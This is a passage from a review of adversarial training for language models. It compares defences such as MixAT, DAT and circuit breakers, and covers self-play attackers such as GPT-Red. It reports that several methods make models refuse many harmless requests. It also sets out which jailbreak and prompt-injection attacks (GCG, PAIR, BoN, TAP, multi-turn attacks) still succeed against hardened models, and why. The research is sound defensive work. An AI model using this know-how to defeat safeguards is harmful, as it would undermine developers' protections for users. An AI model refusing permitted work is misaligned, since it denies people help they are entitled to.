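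The diffusion attack did worse in this test than in the original one, with success rates of 15% and 11%, and PAIR became the main threat. DAT still gave some protection, since the same PAIR attack broke the undefended Llama 3 8B 70% of the time and the LAT version 56%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not repeat the test on CAT or MixAT, so it is unknown whether DAT's varied prompts protect better against the stronger PAIR than those methods do.

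The researchers also found that training on varied prompts had not produced varied refusals. When they sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests from each DAT model, more than 99.6% were the same text. In Qwen2.5-14B, training had made this sentence more probable and other wordings of a refusal much less probable. When they gave that model the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to continue, it almost never returned to a direct refusal. It usually stopped early or fell into a repetitive loop, and in a small share of cases it complied. The training objective pairs many sampled prompts with a narrow set of answers, so it doesn't specify what the model should do once an answer has started differently.

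All of these rates depend on the judge. Hu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the judge's score passed 0.5. When Lüdke and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as the judge instead, the diffusion attack's success on the MixAT model fell from 88% to 45%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated judges become unreliable when the attack, the model or the data changes, and a comparison of defences changes at least the attack and the model. With a threshold of 0.8 and 512 tries, the diffusion attack broke a CAT version of Llama 3 8B on only 12–23% of requests. That rose to 53–57% after the generator was tuned to that model in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). DAT's lead over MixAT is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

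### Variety in other defences

DAT's experiments don't compare a varied set of attacks with an equally large set from a single method. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closer in *CHASE*. They trained an attacker model by trial and error, without showing it any known jailbreaks, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the rewordings that had worked. Across five attack methods not used in training, the average harm score fell by 43.2%. They report that an otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not become similarly robust to the five methods.

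This is better evidence that a broader mix of attacks helps, but the attacker had learned from the target's replies, so its prompts may have been better suited to the target as well as more varied. Training on the broader mix also slightly weakened the model's refusals in languages the mix did not cover. On JailbreakBench, the harm score for requests translated into less common languages rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still low.

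Varying the training attacks made almost no difference to a different kind of defence. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.6% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes together, 96.4% after training on plain requests alone, and 97.2% after training on GCG suffixes alone. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for variety to help. Another possible reason is that the method changes too little of the model to easily learn the surface features of its training attacks. If so, developers would need variety mainly for methods that retrain the model more extensively.

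## Attackers who adapt, and training that renews its attacks

Most tests of hardened language models use standard attacks such as GCG and PAIR without adapting them to get around the defence being tested. A low attack success rate may mean that training removed the model's errors, or only that these attacks no longer find them. Checking the fourth premise, that measured gains are real, requires telling these cases apart. Image researchers use the five warning signs of gradient masking for this, but not all of them work for text.

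### Masking without gradients

Many attacks on language models use no gradients, but every automated attack relies on some signal. GCG uses gradients, while PAIR uses the target's replies and a judge's score. A defence can make either signal useless even though other attacks could still get harmful answers from the model. R2D2's single fixed refusal may have made PAIR's signal useless in this way.

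Each warning sign is a case where an attacker with less freedom or information does better than one with more. The comparison of single-step with iterative attacks applies directly to embedding perturbations, which are continuous like changes to pixels. For text, the counterpart is a short search that beats a longer one by the same method. This is a useful check on GCG, which ends with a single suffix. It doesn't help with BoN, which succeeds if any of its tries works, so extra tries can't lower its success rate.

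Comparing black-box with white-box attacks is much less informative for text. Gradients predict the effect of swapping tokens poorly, so rewording a request often works better than GCG, even on models with no special defence. A fairer check keeps the attack method fixed and changes only the model on which the attacker develops the attack. Attacks developed on the defended model should work against it at least as well as attacks developed on other models.

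In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested three prompt injection methods against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed on the undefended model worked better than attacks developed with the defence in place. The researchers suspect an effect like gradient masking, where the defence gives the attacker's search poor feedback without fixing the weakness. Some of the eight cases could be chance, and the defences were added instructions and filters, not adversarial training.

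Another sign is an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on how much it can change the input. This sign means little for text, which has no agreed limit to remove, but it still applies to embedding perturbations. An attacker who has the weights and can shift the embeddings by any amount should be able to force almost any answer, so a failure points to a fault in the attack.

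Letting an attacker change the input more should also raise the success rate. In text, this means allowing longer suffixes or more queries. Fu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often with longer suffixes. A rate that falls as suffixes get longer is harder to interpret, because the attacker has more strings to search and the attack may have run out of computing time.

### Circuit breakers

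The remaining sign is that random sampling finds errors gradient attacks miss. This seems to apply to circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that works on a model's internal states. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, training remaps harmful representations to refusal states. In principle, this interrupts a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attack.

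Hu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers on 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 3 |
| PAIR | 30 | 9 |
| Unchanged request, sampled repeatedly | 33 | 13 |
| BoN | 99 | 56 |
| Diffusion attack | 98 | 92 |

BoN's random edits succeeded on 56 requests and GCG on only 3. Even repeating the unchanged request worked more often than GCG. In an image classifier, results like these would be a strong reason to suspect masking.

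Here they are only suggestive, because GCG leaves the request intact and adds a string after it, while BoN scrambles the request itself. The model may have learned to recognise harmful requests in normal spelling, whatever follows them, but not scrambled ones. In that case GCG's gradients could be good but there would be few working suffixes to find, and the weakness would come from gaps in what the training covered rather than from hidden errors.

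BoN also has the advantage of many tries. With 1,000 tries per request, for example, a 0.08% chance of success on each would be enough to succeed on 56% of requests. BoN led GCG by 60 points on the original model and by 53 points with circuit breakers, so the defence can't be the main reason for the gap.

A cleaner test would compare attacks that all add a suffix. If random suffixes, or suffixes developed on another model, broke the defended model more often than suffixes GCG developed directly on it, masking would be the likely explanation.

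The benefit of circuit breakers depends heavily on the test. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breakers to Qwen2.5-7B. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 29.7% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 30.3% against the original.

### The adaptive evaluation of October 2025

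In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the 12 defences train the model on existing attacks. Circuit breakers failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, protect against prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. The team's attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a standard set of stored attacks.

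Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, does not generalise, which directly challenges training on attacks borrowed from other models. In their view, training has brought meaningful robustness only when it optimised the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

Their results support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The team borrows the claim about the training loop from image classifiers, and their 12 defences don't include R2D2, CAT or MixAT, which renew their attacks as the model changes. One of the 12, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained against an optimised attacker, but it failed too, because the team's attack took a form it didn't recognise. Optimising attacks during training is evidently not enough if the attacker later does something different.

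Circuit breakers are also an awkward example of training on existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues classify them this way, but Hu and colleagues list them with methods that alter internal representations. Of the three methods that Nasr and colleagues group together, only circuit breakers concern harmful requests, so the evaluation provides less evidence about borrowed jailbreaks than its headline result suggests. Han and colleagues' consistency training is also a partial exception, since training on stored attacks protected well against a newly trained attacker of the same general kind.

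The evaluation shows whether an attacker can break a defence, not how much harder the defence makes this. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and they warn against comparing attack success rates for different defences. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. On a selected set of cases, they collectively always found a successful attack, compared with 69% for an automated search. Hundreds of people make more varied attempts than one program, so a typical person would not necessarily do better than the program.

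### How far to trust a success rate

A success rate can also be wrong because the judge makes mistakes. Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. The best, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. On the second dataset, which leaves out plain refusals and so contains harder cases, only 64.7% of the successes counted by JailbreakBench's judge were real. The developers of JADES and of another judge each supplied one of the datasets, which may have favoured their judges.

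Such errors matter most when few attacks succeed. If q is the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches and f its false positive rate, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate}=h\,q+f\,(1-q)$$

With q = 2%, h = 90% and f = 5.8%, the measured rate is about 7.5%, and most of the apparent successes are mistakes. A paper that reports a drop from 10% to 7% may have measured very little.

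The problem grows with the number of tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, and an attacker tries 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, the test will count about 63% of requests as broken even if the model never gives a harmful answer. This could have raised BoN's score against circuit breakers. CAT's 0% score under BoN with the same judge doesn't rule this out, because the judge is unlikely to misclassify a model's answers if they are short, uniform refusals.

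Asking only once causes the opposite error. When Hu and colleagues sampled repeatedly, circuit breakers let through harmful answers to 13% of unchanged requests, and a single answer per request would have missed most of these. Testing under only one set of conditions can mislead in the same way. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack and the model fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The new prompts described personality traits and had nothing to do with safety. In the most extreme case, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%.

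In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts made the attack more successful. Picking the worst of five prompts will produce some increases by chance, but not one of 56 points. A personality prompt also cut one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently safer. A developer who compares two defences under a single system prompt may therefore get a ranking that doesn't hold under another.

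Most of the comparisons so far are also limited by small test sets. They use 40 or 100 requests, but reliably distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 1% takes roughly 750 for each model. Nasr and colleagues add that public test sets are easy to overfit, because developers often design their defences with the attacks in those sets in mind.

### Attackers that learn

Developers can respond to adaptive attackers by continuing to train the model on new attacks as it improves. They can train another language model to find these attacks, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

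Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker this way in *Jailbreak-R1*. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a group of prompts, and a judge checks the target's answers. Training then favours the prompts that earn more than the group's average reward. An untrained attacker almost never succeeds against a well-defended model, so nearly every reward is zero and it has little to learn from. Guo and colleagues therefore started with examples of existing attacks and with easier targets.

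Another difficulty is that such attackers tend to repeat themselves. Suppose one style of attack works 60% of the time and another 40%. An attacker that uses the first style with probability p earns, on average,

$$0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)$$

which is highest at p = 1. Reward for success alone therefore teaches the attacker to use one style every time, and a model trained against it will learn to resist only that style. Guo and colleagues added a reward for prompts that differ from the rest of their group. The finished attacker broke between 36% and 89.5% of HarmBench requests on eight models, including 36% on Claude 3.5 and 62% on GPT-4o, so its skill was not confined to one target.

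### Self-play

Training the defender alongside the attacker can also keep the attacker from repeating itself. Once the defender resists one style of attack, that style stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. Training the two against each other is called self-play.

Liu and colleagues built a version for harmful requests called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles. Each round has four steps:

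1. The attacker receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it without changing its purpose.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Both roles learn from their rewards, which mostly point in opposite directions.

The harmless requests stop the defender from earning the highest reward by refusing everything. Suppose the defender gains one point for a response that isn't harmful and one for choosing correctly between refusing and answering, and loses a point for each mistake. Refusing a harmful request or properly answering a harmless one earns two points, while refusing a harmless request earns zero. On an even mix of requests, refusing everything earns an average of one point, compared with two for choosing correctly each time.

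A simplified version of the game comes with a safety guarantee. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the attacker π_A and defender π_D solve

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Safe answers have rewards of at least zero, and a bare refusal always earns exactly zero. The guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt drew an average below zero, the attacker would gain by sending it every time, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

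The argument is sound, but it holds only under strict conditions. It covers only prompts that the attacker could send, and Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites given requests in a single message. It also defines safety as whatever the judge rates safe. Real training adds other rewards, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The theorem gives a reason for both sides to keep learning, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model is safe.

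Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, using reinforcement learning in both cases. The table shows the percentage of stored attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B. The last two versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
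| No extra training | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Self-play and conversations | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 |

Self-play did better on all four test sets without the conversations and on three with them. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against those attacks, but much of that success didn't carry over to the test sets. This is fairly direct evidence that renewing text attacks helps, which the experiments with frozen embedding perturbations couldn't show.

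Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The gains were smaller against attacks that adjusted to the trained model. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, self-play roughly halved PAIR's success rate on two models and cut it by 39% on the third. X-Teaming, which builds an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% to 88% of the time before self-play and still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time after it. Self-RedTeam's attacker had only written single messages.

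### What developers report

Large developers have published more about prompt injection than about harmful requests. A model should ignore an injected instruction and finish the user's task, but to handle a harmful request it has to judge the request itself. It is also easier to tell whether an injection succeeded, because a program can often check whether the model took the attacker's action. Results on injections are therefore useful evidence about renewing attacks, but only indirect evidence about refusals.

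Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that its automated attackers had found. Shi and colleagues first tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the attack methods directly on Gemini 2.5 to try to make it leak a passport number through an email or a calendar event. The table gives the success rates in percent.

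| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average drop was about 47 percentage points, but TAP remained almost fully effective in the calendar case. Shi and colleagues say that without these tests they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference between them. All three attack methods also supplied training data, so the results don't show how the model would do against a new method. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways, so not every change comes from the adversarial training.

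Adding a warning to the prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar case from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, its success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of that protection came from the warning, not the training.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating cycle for an AI agent that operates a web browser. An attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent. It receives the agent's reasoning and actions and can revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work, and had released one by December 2025. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first. The company gives no success rates and considers prompt injection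 "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI published much more detail in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker in self-play against many models, using about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a main GPT-5 model. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

A smaller controlled experiment compared three attackers. Two didn't learn, though one of them could query the defender and revise its attacks, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests. In these tests, users tried to override a developer's instructions, which is closer to jailbreaking than a planted email is but still doesn't test refusal of harmful content.

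GPT-Red is closer to ensemble adversarial training than the word "self-play" suggests, because its attacker learned by attacking earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks then hardened a newer one. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, pushed it to look for weaknesses specific to each model. In one run against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. Other models may be more useful as opponents for a learning attacker than as sources of a fixed stock of attacks.

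GPT-5.6 became much more robust to injections. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. It resisted 95.9% of attacks in one difficult class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on such attacks. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They held out some datasets and all agentic coding from training as well. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Scoring errors kept some of these figures below 100%.

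GPT-Red's training also included a smaller number of harmful requests. The attacker's reward rose as the model's answer came closer to a maximally harmful one. The attacker got no reward for supplying harmful text and asking the model to transform it, which avoids one of the problems with defining an attack on a language model. The robustness results for GPT-5.6, however, concern prompt injection.

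In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, the most relevant evidence on refusals, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's account of Astra's development. In Astra's 2026 system card, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol and reports new rounds of automated attacks and repeated tests with jailbreaks from earlier periods. OpenAI credits new training techniques but doesn't say what they are, so the improvement can't be attributed to renewed attacks.

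### Whether the gap closes or moves

Training that renews its attacks could go in circles, with the defender forgetting how to resist one style of attack as it learns to resist another. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by running attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, and the defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily, so there was little sign of circling, at least within the range of attacks they used. By contrast, when they trained only the attacker, it did well against its own defender but worse against others.

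The range of attacks is the more serious limit. Self-RedTeam trained its models against an attacker that sends a single message, which left them vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. Gemini's training helped little against TAP with an unfamiliar tool. GPT-5.6's figure of under 4% came from a test with GPT-Red, which had also supplied its training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people, which is better evidence of generalisation, but those people had developed their attacks on other models. Such a test can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as Gemini's drop from 92% to 18% shows.

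GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks suggests that training against injections doesn't automatically make refusals reliable, though injection and jailbreak tests differ too much to compare their percentages directly. A developer who wants robust refusals will probably need to train against an attacker that practises on harmful requests, including over several turns. A convincing test would use an attacker of a different design, run by people who had no part in the training. Nobody seems to have published such a test of refusals trained through self-play.

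## What the training costs: over-refusal, lost ability and compute

The fifth premise of the case for training on other models' attacks is that the training's drawbacks are tolerable. A hardened language model may refuse harmless requests, do worse on ordinary tasks, and take a lot of computing power to train. One of these drawbacks can be large while another is small, so a paper that measures only one can miss most of the damage.

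### Harmless requests refused

The table gives three scores from *MixAT*, in percent. The XSTest score is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades the model's answers to open-ended requests.

| Training | Zephyr-7B: XSTest | MMLU | MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B: XSTest | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
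| No defence | 98.8 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.0 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| PAP-AT | 94.0 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 84.4 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 40.0 | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| MixAT with GCG | 56.4 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| CAT | 50.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| LAT | 93.2 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| R2D2 | 33.6 | 56.1 | 50.2 | – | – | – |

On Zephyr-7B, training on PAP's rewordings alone lowered compliance on XSTest by about five points, while MixAT lowered it by 25 and R2D2 by 65. The R2D2 model also answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench's requests.

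Refusing more harmless prompts did not reliably bring more protection. R2D2 and PAP-AT had the same worst-case attack success rate on Zephyr-7B (77.5%), although R2D2 refused 66% of the harmless prompts and PAP-AT only 6%. CAT refused about half of them, but in the worst case attacks succeeded on only three fewer requests out of 40 than they did against PAP-AT.

MixAT caused less over-refusal on Zephyr-7B than on the other five models in the paper. Those five answered between 40% and 59% of the harmless prompts when trained with MixAT, and between 72% and 92% when trained with PAP-AT. The 74.0% for Zephyr-7B comes from one of three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed. The three runs answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless prompts, and all had a worst-case attack success rate of 12.5%. Equally robust models can therefore differ by 26 points in over-refusal because of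 the seed alone, and a developer with enough compute for several runs could keep the model that answers the most harmless prompts.

The plain harmful requests in the training data may cause much of the over-refusal. Zephyr-7B answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts when every training attack in MixAT started from a PAP rewording, but only 45.6% when every attack was a perturbation of a plain request. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is much larger than the spread between seeds. Plain harmful requests are short and direct, like XSTest's prompts, so a model that learns to refuse them under perturbation may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Leaving plain requests out of training has a drawback, however, since the version trained only on perturbed rewordings still answered 7.5% of plain harmful requests.

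### The same model, scored twice

Hu and colleagues also report XSTest scores, but theirs don't match. Both papers tested the original Llama 3 8B and the same publicly released hardened versions of it:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | XSTest in *MixAT* | XSTest in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 66.0 |
| LAT | 63.6 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 47.6 | 45.6 |

The papers nearly agree on the MixAT model but differ by 32 points on the undefended one, so MixAT with GCG lowers compliance by 50 points in one paper and 20 in the other. Because the gap is different for each model, no fixed correction would reconcile the two papers, and XSTest scores are only comparable within a paper. One possible reason for the difference is that the papers score partial refusals differently, which would matter less for a model that usually gives one short, uniform refusal.

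In Hu and colleagues' results, DAT and CAT both answered 46.4% of the harmless prompts on Llama 3 8B, while the version trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations answered 53.6%. In *MixAT*, training on text attacks alone also caused fewer needless refusals than most methods that perturb the embeddings. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT, 46.4% with DAT and 38.8% with MixAT.

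With circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B scored 67.2% on XSTest, slightly above the undefended model. But Hu and colleagues point out that the training data for circuit breakers included XSTest. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats harmless requests it hasn't trained on.

### Why knowledge tests miss the damage

None of the methods in the first table changed MMLU by more than three points, but Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 after MixAT. Grading noise can't explain the drop, because repeated gradings of the same model varied by less than one point.

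Evaluators usually score multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model never writes a sentence and has no chance to refuse. A model can keep all its knowledge and still write worse answers, or refuse to write them. Researchers who measured only MMLU would therefore see almost no drawback to any of these methods.

The test format can also hide damage. The MMLU scores in the table come from tests without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. With the template, R2D2's score dropped from 56.1 to 47.8, while the undefended Zephyr-7B's dropped only from 56.2 to 55.6. Chatbots always use such a template, so the score with the template is more relevant to their users.

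PAP-AT lowered Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score by 15 points and Zephyr-7B's by 7, but the trained models still answered most of XSTest's harmless prompts, so refusals don't explain most of the fall. A more likely cause is the data meant to preserve the model's usefulness. PAP-AT and MixAT train on answers from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and a model that already writes better answers than these may get worse by imitating them. Stronger models did lose more. MixAT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 85.3 to 62.3, and Zephyr-7B's from 61.4 to 54.3.

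The LAT versions in the table lost less on MT-Bench, possibly in part because they penalized drift from the original model instead of using example answers to imitate. But they were also less robust than MixAT, and LAT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 81.0 to 50.3, while MMLU and MT-Bench barely changed. A second LAT version scored 22.9 on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

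Other kinds of defence can also make a model refuse far more often while losing little knowledge. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven defences, none of them adversarial training in the sense used here, on seven models from 2023 and 2024. One defence was fine-tuning on synthetic safety data. When applied to Llama 3, it lowered accuracy on 570 questions adapted from MMLU only from 66% to 62%, but raised the refusal rate on 500 prompts that merely sounded harmful from 19% to 95%. Half of these prompts were controversial, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The attack success rate, below 5% before the fine-tuning, rose slightly, so the extra refusals gave no added protection in this test.

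### What consistency training preserves

Among models trained on a fixed set of attacks, the most robust were trained with on-policy consistency training (OPCT), in which the model learns from its own current answers. Han and colleagues compared how OPCT and BCT, which uses stored refusals, affect ability. GPQA tests graduate-level science, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. Scores are in percent.

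| Model | Training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | BCT | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | OPCT | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | BCT | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | BCT | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

OPCT preserved most of gpt-oss-20b's ability, while BCT destroyed it. But Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both GPQA and MATH-500 after OPCT, which contradicts the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. On that model, OPCT clearly beat BCT only on GPQA. Qwen3-4B kept its science and mathematics scores but lost 16 points on IFEval.

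Both methods trained on only 100 harmful requests, with no ordinary requests to keep the model useful. OPCT probably does less damage because its corrections stay close to what the model already tends to write. Han and colleagues say BCT also caused significantly more over-refusal than OPCT on gpt-oss-20b, but they give no figure. They didn't test conversational quality, where PAP-AT and MixAT had some of their largest losses.

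### Computing power

*MixAT* estimates what it costs to train Zephyr-7B with each method on rented processors, either the A100 or the newer H200.

| Training | Processors | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | $11 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | $9 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8 |

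Attacks written in advance are cheap because they don't depend on the current weights, so the developer can reuse them in every pass through the data and on other models. An attacker model writes each PAP rewording once, and the whole set costs less than a dollar per run. Embedding perturbations must be recomputed as the model changes, but each takes only ten gradient steps. MixAT takes about an hour longer than PAP-AT, mostly because it adds these perturbations to the rewordings. CAT costs more than MixAT only because it trains for 760 steps instead of 300.

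Suffixes take far more compute. In the paper's tests, GCG tries 512 candidate strings at every search step. At that rate, the 100 steps used for each training suffix would require about 51,000 candidates. Only a tenth of the training attacks in MixAT with GCG are suffixes, but they raise the training time on one H200 from about two hours to 16. For Qwen2.5-14B, they raise the training cost from $30 to $243.

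Selecting good attacks also takes computing power. Hu and colleagues had to generate and judge 100,000 answers to choose DAT's training prompts before training started. Regenerating the model's answers is also slower than reusing stored ones. Han and colleagues took about 16 hours to train three models with OPCT and about 20 minutes with BCT, though partly on different hardware.

For small models, testing can take more compute than training. Running GCG on the larger set of 240 requests in *MixAT* would have taken six days on one A100 for each model, 18 times the GPU time it took to train Zephyr-7B with MixAT. Training a powerful attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red takes far more compute than any of this, although its attacks can help harden more than one model.

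### Tuning the trade-off

A developer can choose how much robustness to trade for compliance, both during training and afterwards. During training, the main control is the weight on harmless data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the loss as

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer harmless}}$$

where α is between 0 and 1. To see how refusals spread, they took the harmful requests from the training data and had GPT-4o remove the harmful part while keeping the rest. A request for help with a fraudulent video, for example, becomes a request for help with an ordinary one. Before the training, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed declined 4% of these harmless rewrites. It declined all of them after training with α = 1, and 71% with α = 0.2. The model had evidently learned to associate harmless parts of the requests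 with refusing.

Changing the weight therefore has limited benefit if the harmless data is unlike the requests that the model wrongly refuses. Xue and colleagues compared training with about 22,000 general instructions to training with just 248 harmless examples built from the rewrites. On a set of deliberately difficult harmless prompts, the model refused 99.9% after training with the general instructions and 59.2% after training with the 248 examples, still far above the original 16.8%. The 248 examples also weakened the refusals somewhat, and the model answered 8.0% of one set of plain harmful requests instead of 1.4%.

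The size of this gain is doubtful because the model trained with general instructions also refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, which suggests poorly chosen settings, and because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by matching key phrases. But the direction of the effect matches the WildJailbreak results, where harmless look-alikes made refusals more accurate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They report that models' internal representations don't clearly separate wrongly refused prompts from malicious ones. Training on matched examples rewards a model for learning that distinction, which general conversations rarely require.

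The penalty on drift from the original model is another control. Hu and colleagues varied its strength, along with the number of attack steps, and plotted robustness against XSTest compliance. At every level of compliance, DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT. Even when its compliance was close to the undefended model's, DAT was about as robust as the older methods. But they measured robustness only with the diffusion attack, the kind used in DAT's training, so the comparison favours DAT.

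The developer can also adjust a finished model. *MixAT* trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, which stay frozen. If W₀ is a matrix of original weights and AB is the adapter's contribution, the developer can scale that contribution by a number λ:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

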